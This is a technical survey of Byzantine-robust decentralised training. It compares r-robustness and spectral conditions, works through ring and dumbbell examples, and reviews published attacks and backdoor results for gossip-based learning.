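Another approach is to count the links that leave a set. The *isoperimetric constant* of a graph, i(G), is the smallest number of outgoing links per member among all sets of at most half the nodes. Shahrivar, Pirani and Sundaram (2015), in *Robustness and Algebraic Connectivity of Random Interdependent Networks*, prove that a graph is at least r-robust if i(G) is above r − 1. This is because at least one of any two disjoint sets contains at most half the nodes. Its members have more than r − 1 outgoing links on average, so some member must have at least r.

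Shahrivar and colleagues also explain that, when a graph is divided into two sides, r-robustness requires only one member of one side to have r neighbours on the other. An isoperimetric constant of r requires the members of one side to have an average of r such neighbours each.

The average number of links a node has to the other side of a split can be far below the maximum. In one of their examples, the nodes form four equal groups in a row. Every node in the first group links to every node in the second, and every node in the third links to every node in the fourth. Each node in the second group also links to t nodes in the third, and vice versa. If the groups are large enough, the graph is t-robust. But when the graph is split between the second and third groups, half the nodes on each side have no link to the other side, so the average is only t/2. Enlarging the first and fourth groups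 would lower the average further without changing r.

Computing i(G) exactly is NP-hard, so it doesn't solve the problem by itself. Its value is that µ2 bounds it from below.

### From µ2 to r

Gaucher and colleagues left the connection between r-robustness and µ2 as an open question. One direction follows from known lemmas in a few lines.

Take a set S of s honest nodes out of h, where s is at most h/2, and let c be the number of links between S and the other honest nodes. Give every node in S the value 1 − s/h and every other honest node the value −s/h. These values add up to zero. For any such pattern, the squared differences over all links add up to at least µ2 times the sum of the squared values, because no pattern of disagreement fades more slowly under gossip than the one that belongs to µ2. Each link that leaves S joins two values that differ by 1, and every other link joins equal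 values, so the squared differences add up to c. The squared values add up to s(h − s)/h. Dividing by s gives

c/s ≥ µ2 (h − s)/h ≥ µ2/2

If µ2 is above 2b, the members of any set S containing at most half the honest nodes have, on average, more than b links to honest nodes outside S, so at least one member has b + 1 or more. One of any two disjoint sets contains at most half the honest nodes, so the honest subgraph is (b+1)-robust, which is the exact condition for W-MSR. W-MSR therefore also reaches agreement on any graph where a spectral guarantee for robust gossip applies.

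Lee and Panagou credit the inequality r ≥ µ2/2 to a 2017 paper by Saulnier and others on flocks of robots. Negash and Choi derive a version for teams of drones. *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks for Resilient Cooperation of Multi-Robot Systems* (Bahrami and Jafarnejadsani, 2024) extends it to networks whose links appear and disappear, by averaging the Laplacian over a time window. All of this work uses the µ2 of the whole network, which has no direct connection to the limit that Gaucher and colleagues found. Applied to the honest subgraph, the inequality shows that the spectral condition is the stricter of the two.

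For a single parameter, the graph condition for agreement within the honest nodes' range is the easier one to meet. This is slightly surprising, because Gaucher and colleagues describe such agreement as the harder problem, which it is for whole models.

The inequality can't be improved in general. In the three-clique graph behind the spectral limit, µ2 is 2b and each honest node has only b links to the other honest clique. The honest subgraph is therefore only b-robust, and W-MSR fails there too. The conditions also coincide on the hypercube, where µ2 is 2 and r is 1 at every size, so neither condition covers even one Byzantine neighbour.

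An operator who doesn't know which nodes are Byzantine can only measure µ2 of the whole network. Negash and Choi require it to be above 4F, which makes the whole graph (2F+1)-robust. If the network contains at most F Byzantine nodes in total, µ2 above 3F is enough. Removing a node lowers µ2 by at most 1, a fact that Bahrami and Jafarnejadsani also use, so µ2 of the honest subgraph stays above 2F and W-MSR reaches agreement. For 50 fully linked nodes, µ2 is 50, so the 4F condition guarantees tolerance of 12 Byzantine nodes and the 3F condition guarantees tolerance of 16, the most any method can tolerate.

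### Random graphs

On large random graphs, the gap between r and simpler measures mostly closes. Shahrivar and colleagues study networks made of k layers with n nodes each, in which any two nodes from different layers are linked with probability p. If there are no links within layers, the graph becomes r-robust at the threshold

p = (ln n + (r − 1) ln ln n) / ((k − 1)n)

The same threshold applies to the much weaker property that every node has at least r neighbours. As random links are added, the graph therefore becomes r-robust at about the point when every node has r neighbours. Adding links within layers cannot reduce robustness. For two layers of 1,000 nodes and r = 3, the threshold p is about 0.011, so each node needs about 11 links to the other layer on average. A 3-robust network tolerates one Byzantine neighbour per honest node, wherever the Byzantine nodes are.

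Ordinary random graphs behave the same way. Zhao, Yağan and Gligor (2019), in *On Connectivity and Robustness in Random Intersection Graphs*, prove similar laws for networks in which two nodes can link only if they share an item. For example, two sensors may need a shared cryptographic key to communicate securely.

These results hold in the limit as n grows with r fixed, so they don't guarantee anything about a particular network. A randomly drawn network can still contain a weak cut, and finding that cut is the hard problem described above.

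Shahrivar and colleagues show that r and µ2 both grow in proportion to np when p is somewhat larger, so that the average number of links to other layers stays clearly above ln n. On such graphs the two conditions therefore differ by at most a constant factor.

### Building a graph with a known r

Designers can avoid the hard computation by building a graph whose r they already know. The simplest method is to start with a small r-robust graph and add nodes one at a time, linking each to at least r existing nodes. The graph stays r-robust after each addition. If one of two disjoint sets contains only the new node, that node has at least r neighbours outside the set. Otherwise, both sets contain old nodes, and at least one of those nodes already had r old neighbours outside its set.

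LeBlanc and colleagues relate this to preferential attachment, a model of growing networks in which new nodes tend to link to nodes that already have many links. But the proof doesn't depend on which existing nodes a new node links to. If each new node links to the r most recent arrivals, the network becomes a long strip that is still r-robust, but its µ2 shrinks towards zero as the strip grows. If new nodes link to existing nodes at random, the network doesn't form a long strip and mixes much faster.

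Lee and Panagou find the fewest links a graph needs to reach the maximum, r = ⌈n/2⌉. A graph with 2r − 1 nodes needs at least 3r(r − 1)/2 links. Their construction has r − 1 hubs that link to every other node, and the remaining r nodes form a tree, which is a connected graph without loops.

This works because, of any two disjoint non-empty sets, the smaller has a member with at least r neighbours outside it. That set has at most r − 1 members, and at least r nodes lie outside it. If it contains a hub, the hub links to all of those nodes. If it contains no hub, every member has all r − 1 hubs as outside neighbours. The set can't contain the whole tree, so at least one member also has a tree neighbour outside, which brings its total to at least r.

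With 13 nodes and r = 7, the construction uses 63 links, while a complete graph uses 78. For 14 nodes, a similar design uses 67 instead of 91. Lee and Panagou simulated W-MSR on both, with up to three malicious neighbours per honest node, and the honest nodes agreed each time. On larger graphs the saving approaches a quarter of the links, so maximum robustness always requires a dense network. Lee and Panagou later extended the method to (r, s)-robustness, the exact condition for tolerating a fixed total number of malicious nodes.

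A graph with the fewest links for its r does worse on the spectral condition. In the 13-node design, µ2 is the number of hubs plus the µ2 of the tree, so it is above 6 and at most 7. If all 13 nodes are honest, W-MSR tolerates six Byzantine neighbours per node, the spectral limit is three, and the guarantee for CS+ (the clipping rule with ρ = 2) covers one. The complete graph with 13 nodes has 15 more links, which leave r and the W-MSR limit unchanged but raise µ2 to 13. The spectral limit therefore doubles to six, and the CS+ guarantee covers three.

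### Four honest subgraphs

The next table compares the conditions on four honest subgraphs with unit weights. The last three columns show how many Byzantine neighbours each honest node may have.

| Honest subgraph | Honest neighbours per node | r | µ2 | W-MSR | Spectral limit | CS+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete graph, 34 nodes | 33 | 17 | 34 | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| Two cliques of 10, four cross-links per node | 13 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
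| Large random graph | 16 | at least 5 | about 8.25 | at least 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Ring of 100, each node linked to 8 on either side | 16 | 8 | 0.79 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

W-MSR allows r − 1 Byzantine neighbours. The spectral limit is the largest b for which 2b < µ2, and CS+ requires 4b < µ2.

In the complete graph, r is 17 and µ2 is 34. The spectral limit is 16, the same as for W-MSR, because 2 × 16 = 32 is below 34 but 2 × 17 is not. The limit for CS+ is 8, because 4 × 8 = 32 is the largest multiple of four below 34.

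In the two cliques, no node has more than four links to the other clique, so r is at most 4. Disagreement between the cliques fades most slowly, and its eigenvalue is twice the number of cross-links per node, so µ2 is 8. By the inequality above, r is also at least 4, so it is exactly 4. The limits are the largest whole numbers that stay below 8 when multiplied by 2 and by 4, which are three and one.

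The W-MSR condition and the spectral limit give the same result on these two graphs because every node in the weakest group has the same number of neighbours outside it, so the average and maximum of that number are equal.

For large random graphs in which every node has 16 neighbours, µ2 is close to 16 − 2√15, or about 8.25. The inequality gives r ≥ 4.13, and since r is a whole number, it is at least 5. So W-MSR tolerates at least four Byzantine neighbours, the same as the spectral limit. The true value of r may be higher but is impractical to compute.

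The ring has as many links per node as the random graph but gives very different results. The ring's µ2, the sum of 2 − 2cos(2πj/100) for j from 1 to 8, is 0.79. This is too small for the µ2 condition to allow even one Byzantine neighbour, but W-MSR tolerates seven.

### Why the ring's robustness doesn't depend on its length

If each node in a ring links to the k nearest nodes on either side, and the ring has at least 2k + 2 nodes, then r is exactly k.

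The ring's robustness can't be higher than k, because if an attacker cuts the ring into two halves, the nodes at the ends of each half have k neighbours in the other half and the rest have fewer.

To see that it is never lower, take any two disjoint non-empty sets. The ring has a node u from the first set and a node v from the second with no member of either set between them. Let d be the number of steps from u to v.

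If d is greater than k, the k nearest nodes to u on that side belong to neither set, so u already has k neighbours outside its set.

If d is at most k, u and v are neighbours. Count the neighbours that u has outside the first set and those that v has outside the second, and add the two counts:

- u and v each count the other, which contributes 2.
- The d − 1 nodes between them are neighbours of both and belong to neither set, so each counts twice. They contribute 2(d − 1).
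- A further 2k − 2d nodes, beyond u on one side and beyond v on the other, are also neighbours of both. None of them can belong to both sets, so each counts at least once.

The total is at least 2 + 2(d − 1) + (2k − 2d) = 2k, so u or v has at least k neighbours outside its own set.

This argument does not depend on the length of the ring. Usevitch and Panagou (2017), in *r-Robustness and (r, s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs*, found that length doesn't matter for rings with one-way links either. When each node receives from the k nodes before it, r is k/2, rounded up. In both cases r is half the number of incoming links per node, so 16 incoming links give r = 8 on either kind of ring. For two-way rings, they quote an older general bound that guarantees only r = 4 for the ring in the table.

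µ2, on the other hand, falls to about a quarter each time the length doubles. On a ring with k = 8, it is above 2 only up to 62 honest nodes, so on any longer ring no spectral guarantee covers even one Byzantine neighbour. On a ring of 1,000 nodes, µ2 is 0.008 and W-MSR still tolerates seven. No formula can therefore bound µ2 from below using r alone. A lower bound has to take account of the size of the graph as well.

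The count of outgoing links shows the same contrast. Half of the 100-node ring has 36 links to the other half at each end, or 72 links for 50 nodes, an average of 1.44 per node. The nodes at the ends have eight each, which is all W-MSR needs, but most nodes have none.

### Agreement somewhere in the range, or progress towards the average

The results for the ring are consistent because the two conditions guarantee different things. With W-MSR, the honest nodes eventually agree on some value within their starting range. The spectral condition guarantees that a single round brings them closer, on average, to their mean. An attacker on the ring can prevent this single-round improvement without stopping the honest nodes from eventually agreeing on a value within that range.

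Suppose the values on the 100-node ring rise from 0 to 50 in steps of one over half the ring and fall back to 0 over the other half, so the mean is 25. Every honest node also has seven Byzantine neighbours and runs W-MSR with F = 7 and equal weights.

Suppose a node holds 30. Its honest neighbours hold 22 to 29 and 31 to 38, and its Byzantine neighbours all send 38. The node discards the seven largest values, which are all 38s, and the seven smallest, which are 22 to 28. The remaining values, including its own, are 29 to 38. Their average is 33.5, so the node moves away from the mean. Byzantine neighbours can push nodes that hold values below 25 downwards in the same way.

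This works everywhere except near the top and bottom of the range, where nodes have too few honest neighbours with more extreme values. After one round, the range has shrunk from 50 to about 47, as the W-MSR theorem requires, but the average squared distance from the mean has risen 30%, from 209 to 272.

Agreement can also be very slow. Suppose half the ring holds 0 and the other half holds 10, and the Byzantine neighbours send every node the value its half holds. A node at the edge of the zero half has eight neighbours that hold 10. It discards seven of those 10s and averages the eighth with 16 zeros, which moves it to 0.59. With plain averaging and no Byzantine nodes, it would have moved to 4.7.

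The next node has only seven neighbours that hold 10, and it discards them all. In the second round, it has eight neighbours with values above its own but keeps only the 0.59, so it moves to 0.035. The effect shrinks by a factor of 17 with each further node. The tenth node from the border first moves in round ten, by about five trillionths.

In a pure averaging task, the nodes could in principle wait for W-MSR to bring them together. In training, each gradient step can create new disagreement, particularly if different parts of the ring hold different data, so the nodes may drift apart faster than W-MSR brings them together.

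A zero in the spectral columns means only that no guarantee exists. On the same ring, with the rising and falling values and a step size of 1/25, a round of CS+ lowers the error by about 3% when each node has one Byzantine neighbour pushing it away from the mean. With two such neighbours, the error rises by about 0.5%. The spectral limit on this ring is therefore only slightly conservative for progress towards the average, while the seven that W-MSR tolerates applies only to eventual agreement.

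## What changes when the nodes train a deep network

When nodes only average, the consensus theorems of LeBlanc and colleagues guarantee agreement within the range of the honest starting values. But a neural network starts from small random parameters, and training is useful because it moves them away from those values. The range of honest values can still limit what averaging does within a single round, but every gradient step can widen that range.

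### Every gradient step adds disagreement

Let D be the disagreement among honest nodes, measured as the root-mean-square distance of their models from the mean. Suppose that local training adds at most s to D in each round, and that gossip multiplies squared distances by α, and therefore D by √α. After one full round, the disagreement is at most √α(D + s). It stops growing when this equals D, which gives

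D = s√α / (1 − √α)

For robust gossip with the largest safe step, the theorem in the section on robust gossip gives α = 1 − γ(1 − δ), where δ is the share of the tolerance that the attackers have used up. With the clipping rule CS+, δ is 0.5 both for eight fully linked honest nodes with one Byzantine node and for two cliques of 192 honest nodes where each node has four cross-links and one Byzantine neighbour. The first network has γ = 1, so α is 0.5, while the second has γ of about 0.04, so α is about 0.98.

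| Situation | γ = 1 | γ = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers at δ = 0.5, steps differ in the same way every round | 2.4 s | 98 s |
| Attackers at δ = 0.5, steps differ at random | 1.0 s | 7 s |
| No attackers, steps differ in the same way every round | 0 | 24 s |
| No attackers, steps differ at random | 0 | 3.4 s |

The figures with attackers are upper bounds. Random differences come from small batches and partly cancel over time, so the squares of their lengths add up, rather than the lengths themselves. Persistent differences come from the data. If one clique holds photographs of cats and the other holds photographs of dogs, their gradients disagree in much the same way every round, and the disagreement can build up to 98 times what one step adds.

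Analyses of decentralised training without attackers give bounds of the same form. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of a Single Global Merging in Decentralized Learning*, bound D² by a multiple of (1 − p)/p², where p is the fraction of the squared disagreement that a round of gossip removes. Setting α = 1 − p in the formula above gives this expression multiplied by s² and a factor between 1 and 4.

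The formula is optimistic because it leaves out an effect of training: nodes with different models also compute different gradients, which increases their disagreement. If gradients change at most at a rate L, this effect adds at most ηLD to the disagreement D each round, where η is the learning rate. The bound then stays finite only if ηL is below 1/√α − 1, which is 0.41 for γ = 1 and 0.01 for γ = 0.04. *Robust Collaborative Learning with Linear Gradient Overhead* analyses a harder case, in which disagreement between models and disagreement between momentum vectors increase each other. Its theorem controls both by limiting the learning rate to 1/(12L) at α = 0.5 and about 1/(360L) at α = 0.98.

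A smaller learning rate reduces s, but some disagreement doesn't come from gradients. *FedSharp* (Sinha, Farajzadeh and colleagues, 2026) shows that noise from imperfect communication channels accumulates as models pass from node to node, and that it matters more as the learning rate falls.

### Averaging two good networks

Agreement helps only if the models between two good models are also good, which is true for convex losses. The loss (x² − 1)², for example, is not convex and is zero at x = −1 and x = 1. If some honest nodes hold −1 and the rest hold 1, they all already have perfect models. W-MSR allows them to agree on any number in between, including 0, where the loss is 1, its highest value in that interval. The slope of the loss at 0 is also zero, so a theorem that guarantees only a small gradient doesn't rule out this outcome.

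Nodes can reach it without an attacker. If two nodes start at −1 and 1 and train with a learning rate of 0.01, they meet at 0 whenever gossip closes more than about 4% of the gap per round. With weaker gossip, they stay on opposite sides of 0. In this example, any slight asymmetry eventually moves both nodes towards −1 or 1, but the average of two large networks is not guaranteed to lie so close to a good solution.

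Neural networks have many equivalent solutions because the order of their hidden neurons is arbitrary. A small network that outputs max(0, w₁x) + max(0, w₂x) computes the absolute value of x with weights (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Averaging the two sets of weights gives (0, 0), and the network then outputs 0 for every input.

Convergence theorems usually avoid part of this problem by assuming that all honest nodes start from the same model. *Robust Collaborative Learning with Linear Gradient Overhead* and the theorem by Zhu and colleagues both make this assumption. Operators can easily satisfy it by giving every node the same random seed.

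In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, a little communication was enough for separately trained networks to average into a good model, even without a shared pretrained model to start from. They trained image classifiers on 32 nodes with very different data. In each round, each node had a 0.2 probability of contacting one random peer, which amounts to about 60 contacts over 300 rounds. The individual models did badly on the full range of test images, but averaging all of them once at the end gave a model nearly as good as one from federated learning. When nodes never communicated, the individual models did about as badly, and their average was useless.

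They also found that communication is most valuable late in training. They argue that the tolerable disagreement shrinks with the gradient, so nodes can drift apart early with little harm but must be close together near the end. None of these experiments included attackers. The final merge is a plain average, which a single Byzantine node could move anywhere. Zhu and colleagues suggest approximating it with several rounds of gossip, but if those rounds use a robust rule, the bias described in the section on robust gossip builds up instead.

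A filter can cut off communication even without an attack. In an experiment by He and colleagues on their dumbbell graph of two cliques, every node had the same kind of data and there were no attackers. When the nodes filtered with the geometric median or the trimmed mean, the average model within each clique was over 80% accurate on CIFAR-10, but the average over both cliques was below 30% because the cliques had settled on different solutions. Every node had a useful model, so measuring accuracy node by node would not have revealed the failure.

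### The error floor from different data

If honest nodes hold different data, some error remains however long they train and however well they are connected. Two situations that produce identical messages show why. In both, f of the n nodes may be Byzantine, n − f nodes behave as if their loss were x²/2, and the other f behave as if theirs were (x − c)²/2.

- If the f unusual nodes are Byzantine, the best model for the honest nodes is x = 0.
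- If the unusual nodes are honest, and f Byzantine nodes hide in the majority by following the protocol, a share q = f/(n − f) of the honest nodes is unusual. The best model is then x = qc.

An algorithm can't tell these situations apart, so it returns the same x in both and is at least qc/2 away from one of the two answers. For these losses, that distance equals the size of the average honest gradient. In the second situation, the heterogeneity ζ² (the average squared distance of honest gradients from their mean) is q(1 − q)c². The squared gradient that remains is therefore at least

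q²c²/4 = qζ² / (4(1 − q))

With two Byzantine nodes out of 20, this is ζ²/32. *Robust Collaborative Learning with Linear Gradient Overhead* cites a general lower bound proportional to (f/n)ζ², and its own algorithm reaches an error of that order on fully linked networks. But the constants differ widely. With one Byzantine node in 100, the paper's theorem allows a floor of about 134ζ², while the argument above rules out only floors below ζ²/392.

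Suppose that every honest node's gradient is always within ζ of the honest average. If a node ignores its neighbours and trains until its own gradient is zero, the honest average gradient at its model has a squared norm of at most ζ². A theorem with a floor above ζ² therefore doesn't prove that cooperating is better than training alone.

The floor for robust gossip with several rounds per gradient step is δζ²/(γ(1 − δ)²), up to a constant. Even if that constant were 1, the floor would be below ζ² only for δ under 0.38 on a fully linked network, and for δ under about 0.037 at γ = 0.04. With CS+, meeting the 0.037 threshold would require µ2 to be at least 108 for a single Byzantine neighbour. On sparse graphs, the proven benefit of cooperation therefore disappears with far fewer attackers than the spectral limit allows.

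The floor may be lower when the nodes train a large neural network. ζ² bounds the differences between honest gradients at every model, but a model that fits all the honest data perfectly has a zero gradient at every honest node. He and colleagues note that, in federated learning, robust methods can avoid the floor for overparameterised models, which can fit the data this way. The shared-minimiser case in the section on gradient steps works for the same reason. It is unclear how close real training runs come to a perfect fit, particularly when a model is trained on more data than it can memorise.

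When nodes hold different data, filters can cause more error than the lower bound requires. He et al. gave one clique of a dumbbell graph the digits 0 to 4 and the other the digits 5 to 9. Three existing filters discarded the one unusual message that arrived from the other clique and stayed at 50% accuracy, again without any attackers. ClippedGossip shortens such a message instead of discarding it, and performed about as well as plain averaging.

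If the poisoned nodes only have false labels, it may be better not to filter. *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* compares the plain weighted average with filters that always follow a unanimous majority. When honest data differs so much that honest gradients are as unusual as poisoned ones, the error of the plain average grows with the square of the poisoned share of the whole network, while the error of the best such filter grows with the square of the largest poisoned share in any neighbourhood.

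In the paper's fan graph, one poisoned node links to all nine honest nodes, which are otherwise connected in a line. The poisoned share is 1/10 overall but 1/3 among an end node and its neighbours, so the filter's error is about 11 times as large. Experiments on this graph agreed with this analysis when each node held different classes. When all nodes held similar data, filters such as IOS did better than the plain average.

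### Attacks that hide in honest noise

Early experiments with BRIDGE used Byzantine nodes that sent random vectors, which are easy to filter. *Robust Collaborative Learning with Linear Gradient Overhead* retested BRIDGE on CIFAR-10 with 3 Byzantine nodes out of 16 and four more carefully designed attacks. BRIDGE's accuracy stayed around 10%, no better than guessing.

One of those attacks, "A Little Is Enough", keeps its changes within the noise of honest gradients. Suppose honest models differ by independent noise with standard deviation σ in each of d parameters. Two honest models are then about σ√(2d) apart. The attackers estimate the honest mean, shift every parameter by zσ, and all send the result. Their model is about σ√(d(1 + z²)) from each honest one, which for z below 1 is less than the distance between two honest models. A rule that discards the most distant models therefore keeps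 the false ones and removes honest ones. Trimming each parameter doesn't reliably help either, because a value half a standard deviation from the mean is rarely among the most extreme.

Each round does little harm, but the attackers can push in the same direction every time, while the noise in honest updates averages out. In another attack, inner product manipulation, the attackers send a small multiple of the honest average update with its sign reversed, which can make the combined update point in a direction that increases the loss.

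The main defence against gradient noise is momentum. At a fixed model, a running average of gradients with coefficient β has (1 − β)/(1 + β) times the noise variance of a single gradient. For β = 0.99, this reduces the standard deviation by a factor of 14, and the deviations that attackers can disguise as noise shrink by the same factor. *Robust Collaborative Learning with Linear Gradient Overhead* proves that momentum removes the σ² part of its algorithm's error floor. However, the running average includes gradients from older models, so it lags behind the gradient at the current model. Momentum also can't remove ζ², because the differences between nodes' data are the same every round and don't average out.

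### Attacks that widen existing disagreement

Other attacks use the shape of the graph. In the *dissensus* attack, which He and colleagues introduced, a Byzantine node adds up the pull that an honest node receives from its honest neighbours and sends a value that pulls the other way. The poisoned node in the first section's triangle did this and exactly cancelled the honest averaging. A stronger version drives the honest nodes apart.

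Gaucher and colleagues point out that this attack is optimised for only one round ahead. Gossip quickly removes some of the disagreement the attack creates. Their *spectral heterogeneity* attack is aimed entirely at the pattern of disagreement that gossip removes most slowly, which is the eigenvector for µ2.

On the line A–B–C with the values 0, 3 and 9, the dissensus attack pushes the nodes in the proportions −3, −3 and 6. This push is the sum of a slow pattern, (−4.5, 0, 4.5), and a fast one, (1.5, −3, 1.5). The next round of gossip removes the fast pattern completely. The spectral attack pushes only in the slow pattern, so it moves A and C apart without moving B. On a larger network, it usually pushes apart two halves that are poorly connected to each other.

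On MNIST, Gaucher and colleagues found that this attack harmed ClippedGossip, the trimmed sum and IOS more than dissensus or "A Little Is Enough" did, while CS+ withstood it.

Against CS+, these attacks need the honest nodes to disagree. That disagreement fades in a pure averaging task, but in training, gradient steps add more every round. On a slowly mixing graph with different data in each half, the honest gradients already push the halves apart, and the attackers only have to widen the gap.

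### Mixing first, or removing suspects

Another defence is to make honest models more alike before a filter compares them. In *bucketing*, a node puts the models it receives into random groups, averages each group, and filters the averages. This reduces the variation among honest models, but each Byzantine model corrupts its group's average. If 3 of a node's 20 models are Byzantine and the node groups them in pairs, up to 3 of the 10 averages are corrupted, so the bad share rises from 15% to as much as 30%. Nodes on sparse graphs have few models to group and may be unable to tolerate this increase.

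On the dumbbell with split digits, He and colleagues found that bucketing raised the trimmed mean's accuracy above 50% but improved the geometric median's by only one percentage point. Adding a second link between the cliques nearly doubled the spectral gap but left both filters stuck at low accuracy. Combining the two changes improved all the filters.

Nearest-neighbour mixing replaces each received model with the average of the models closest to it. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (El Mrini, Farhadkhani and Guerraoui, 2025) cites a result showing that this reduces the error of Krum and both kinds of median to the order of the share of attackers. The paper's own method combines momentum with robust aggregation, and each node fetches models from a few random peers in every round. The method's error bound still has a floor proportional to the share of attackers times the heterogeneity.

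Zhang and colleagues try to remove the floor by finding the Byzantine nodes and cutting them off. Their method has three phases:

1. The nodes train for a while with any suitable robust method.
2. Each node computes two gradients from separate batches of reserved data and sends them to its neighbours. The neighbours score one another's gradients and cut links to those above a threshold, which they choose to limit the expected share of false accusations.
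3. The remaining network trains with weighted averaging and no filter.

The honest nodes provably converge without any remaining error, as fast as if there had been no attack. This doesn't contradict the lower bound, because the proof assumes that all honest nodes draw their data from one distribution and defines Byzantine nodes as those whose data comes from another. An honest node with rare data would therefore look Byzantine. A Byzantine node that behaved well until the links were fixed would not be filtered afterwards.

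Some defences test each received model on the node's own data and keep the one with the lowest loss. Sinha and colleagues show that attackers can exploit this when communication is noisy by imitating averages of honest models. Such an average probably has a lower loss than any single honest model because some of the noise cancels. In their defence, the nodes form a ring and each node keeps the models of the 2b nodes before it, of which at least b must be honest. The node then screens, ranks and averages these models.

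In a test with 33 Byzantine nodes out of 100, the method was far more accurate than one that selects a single model. Although the network is wired as a ring, each node therefore depends on 66 models, about two thirds of the network and one fewer than the 67 neighbours that W-MSR would need.

### Backdoors

A backdoored model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image, and then gives the answer the attacker chose. Neither agreement theorems nor convergence theorems rule out backdoors. Agreement theorems limit where the parameters end up, but a harmful model may lie within those limits. Convergence theorems limit the gradient of the honest nodes' loss, but honest data contains no triggered inputs, so a backdoor need not change that loss.

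*BackDFL* (Bouchiha, Blanc and Han, 2026) tested 13 defences on a network of 20 nodes with 10 neighbours each. Three malicious nodes had poisoned a quarter of their own training data. The strongest attack, IBA, optimises its trigger to escape detection. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded on at least 68% of triggered images at the worst-affected honest node, whichever defence the nodes used. With similar data on all nodes, the least accurate honest node still classified 81% to 85% of ordinary images correctly, so a routine accuracy check would have shown little wrong. Averaged over all the tests, ClippedGossip was the weakest defence.

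The task also mattered. On German traffic signs, six of the 13 defences held the same attack to 10% or less when nodes had similar data, but only three kept it below 50% when their data differed. Under Multi-Krum, which relies on honest models being close together, the figure rose from 5% to 84%.

Bouchiha and colleagues give two reasons why defences that work with a server fail without one. A node sees too few models to recognise an unusual one reliably. Its own model also absorbs part of each poisoned update that gets through, so later poisoned updates look more like its own. W-MSR, ClippedGossip and CS+ all use the node's own model as their reference point, which is sound for reaching agreement but doesn't make the model's behaviour trustworthy.

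They also adapted BALANCE, a defence in which each node accepts only models close to its own. Their version sets the acceptance distance from the median and scatter of the distances a node observes, and tightens it over time. It was one of the two most consistent defences overall. However, against IBA on CIFAR-10 with similar data across nodes, the backdoor worked on 90% of triggered images under the adapted rule and 73% under the original.

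## Measured tolerance on sparse and dense networks

The conditions based on r and µ2 both predict how many Byzantine neighbours a network can tolerate, so experiments on fixed graphs can test them. Few papers report r or µ2, but many describe their graphs well enough to compute both for the honest subgraph. W-MSR tolerates r − 1 Byzantine neighbours per honest node, and the spectral limit is the largest b for which 2b is below µ2. Both limits concern the worst possible attack, so a successful run with more Byzantine neighbours doesn't refute them.

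### Dumbbells

He and colleagues deliberately tested graphs that the trimming conditions exclude. Their largest dumbbell has ten honest nodes in each clique and a single link between the cliques. It has r = 1 and µ2 = 0.17, so both limits on poisoned nodes are zero. With the degree-based averaging weights from the first section, this µ2 gives a spectral gap of 0.0154, the value they report.

The r-condition explains why trimming failed here even without attackers. The node at the end of the bridge receives only one value from the other clique, and a rule that drops one value at each extreme can drop that one.

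He and colleagues then put one Byzantine node in each clique of a smaller dumbbell with five honest nodes per clique (r = 1, µ2 = 0.30). Both attackers used the dissensus attack. ClippedGossip was the only robust rule that brought the cliques to agreement, although the spectral limit for this graph is zero. The limit uses b at the worst-placed node, but the two bridge nodes, which mattered most, had no Byzantine neighbours. He and colleagues suspect that an average of the Byzantine weights could replace the maximum in their theory.

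In a third test, the reported spectral gap of 0.043 matches a layout in which each attacker also links to the bridge node of its clique. ClippedGossip performed similarly with clipping thresholds from 0.1 to 10. However, the test used bit flipping, label flipping and "A Little Is Enough", none of which exploits the shape of the graph.

Only one of the dumbbell tests increases the Byzantine weight in steps while keeping the honest subgraph and its weights fixed. It has 11 honest nodes and up to three Byzantine ones, which hold up to half the averaging weight at the nodes they attack. The test uses a dissensus attack of strength 1.5, and a strength of 1 would exactly cancel honest averaging under plain gossip. ClippedGossip's accuracy fell markedly as the Byzantine weight grew. At the highest weights, the average of all honest models did worse than the average within either clique, so the cliques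 had settled on different solutions.

### A ring, a small world and a torus

The other graphs in the same paper are also small. All these runs train a network with two convolutional layers on MNIST. He and colleagues plot most of the accuracies as curves, so the table records outcomes.

| Honest subgraph | r | µ2 | Limit (W-MSR / spectral) | Byzantine neighbours tested | ClippedGossip | Trimmed mean |
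|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dumbbell, 10 + 10 | 1 | 0.17 | 0 / 0 | 0 | Close to plain averaging | Stuck at 50% with split digits |
| Dumbbell, 5 + 5 | 1 | 0.30 | 0 / 0 | 1, none at the bridge | Agreement | No agreement |
| Ring of 5 | 1 | 1.38 | 0 / 0 | 2 | Succeeds | Sometimes succeeds |
| Ring of 5 | 1 | 1.38 | 0 / 0 | 3 at one node, 2 elsewhere | Succeeds | Fails |
| Small world of 10 | 1 | At most 1 | 0 / 0 | 1 or 2 at a few nodes | Best of the rules | Behind the geometric median |
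| Torus, 3 by 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 / 1 | 1 or 2 at a few nodes | Best of the rules | Behind the geometric median |

On the ring, ClippedGossip still produced good models when 11 of the 16 nodes were Byzantine. But every honest node had the same kind of data, so a node that ignored its neighbours would also have learned the task. The clipping threshold of 0.1 kept the influence of all neighbours small, including honest ones. The test therefore shows that clipping can protect a node from its neighbours, but not that the node benefits from them.

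Trimming showed a weakness on the same ring. When each honest node had two Byzantine neighbours, it and its two honest neighbours still outnumbered the attackers, and the trimmed mean and geometric median sometimes withstood the attack. Adding one more Byzantine neighbour to a single node always ruined training for the whole ring.

The small-world graph is a ring of ten nodes in which each link has a 15% chance of moving to a random new endpoint. It has only ten links, so neither r nor µ2 can exceed 1, however the links are arranged. The honest nodes held different data. Two attackers, each linked to randomly chosen honest nodes, used attacks from server-based federated learning. ClippedGossip did best under every attack.

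The torus is the only graph in the table with a limit above zero, but its published description is inconsistent. He and colleagues state that each honest node has three honest neighbours, but each node in a 3 by 3 torus has four. They also report a spectral gap of 0.131, while a torus with their weights would have a gap between 0.4 and 0.6. The tested graph was probably sparser than a torus, so the computed limit may not apply to it.

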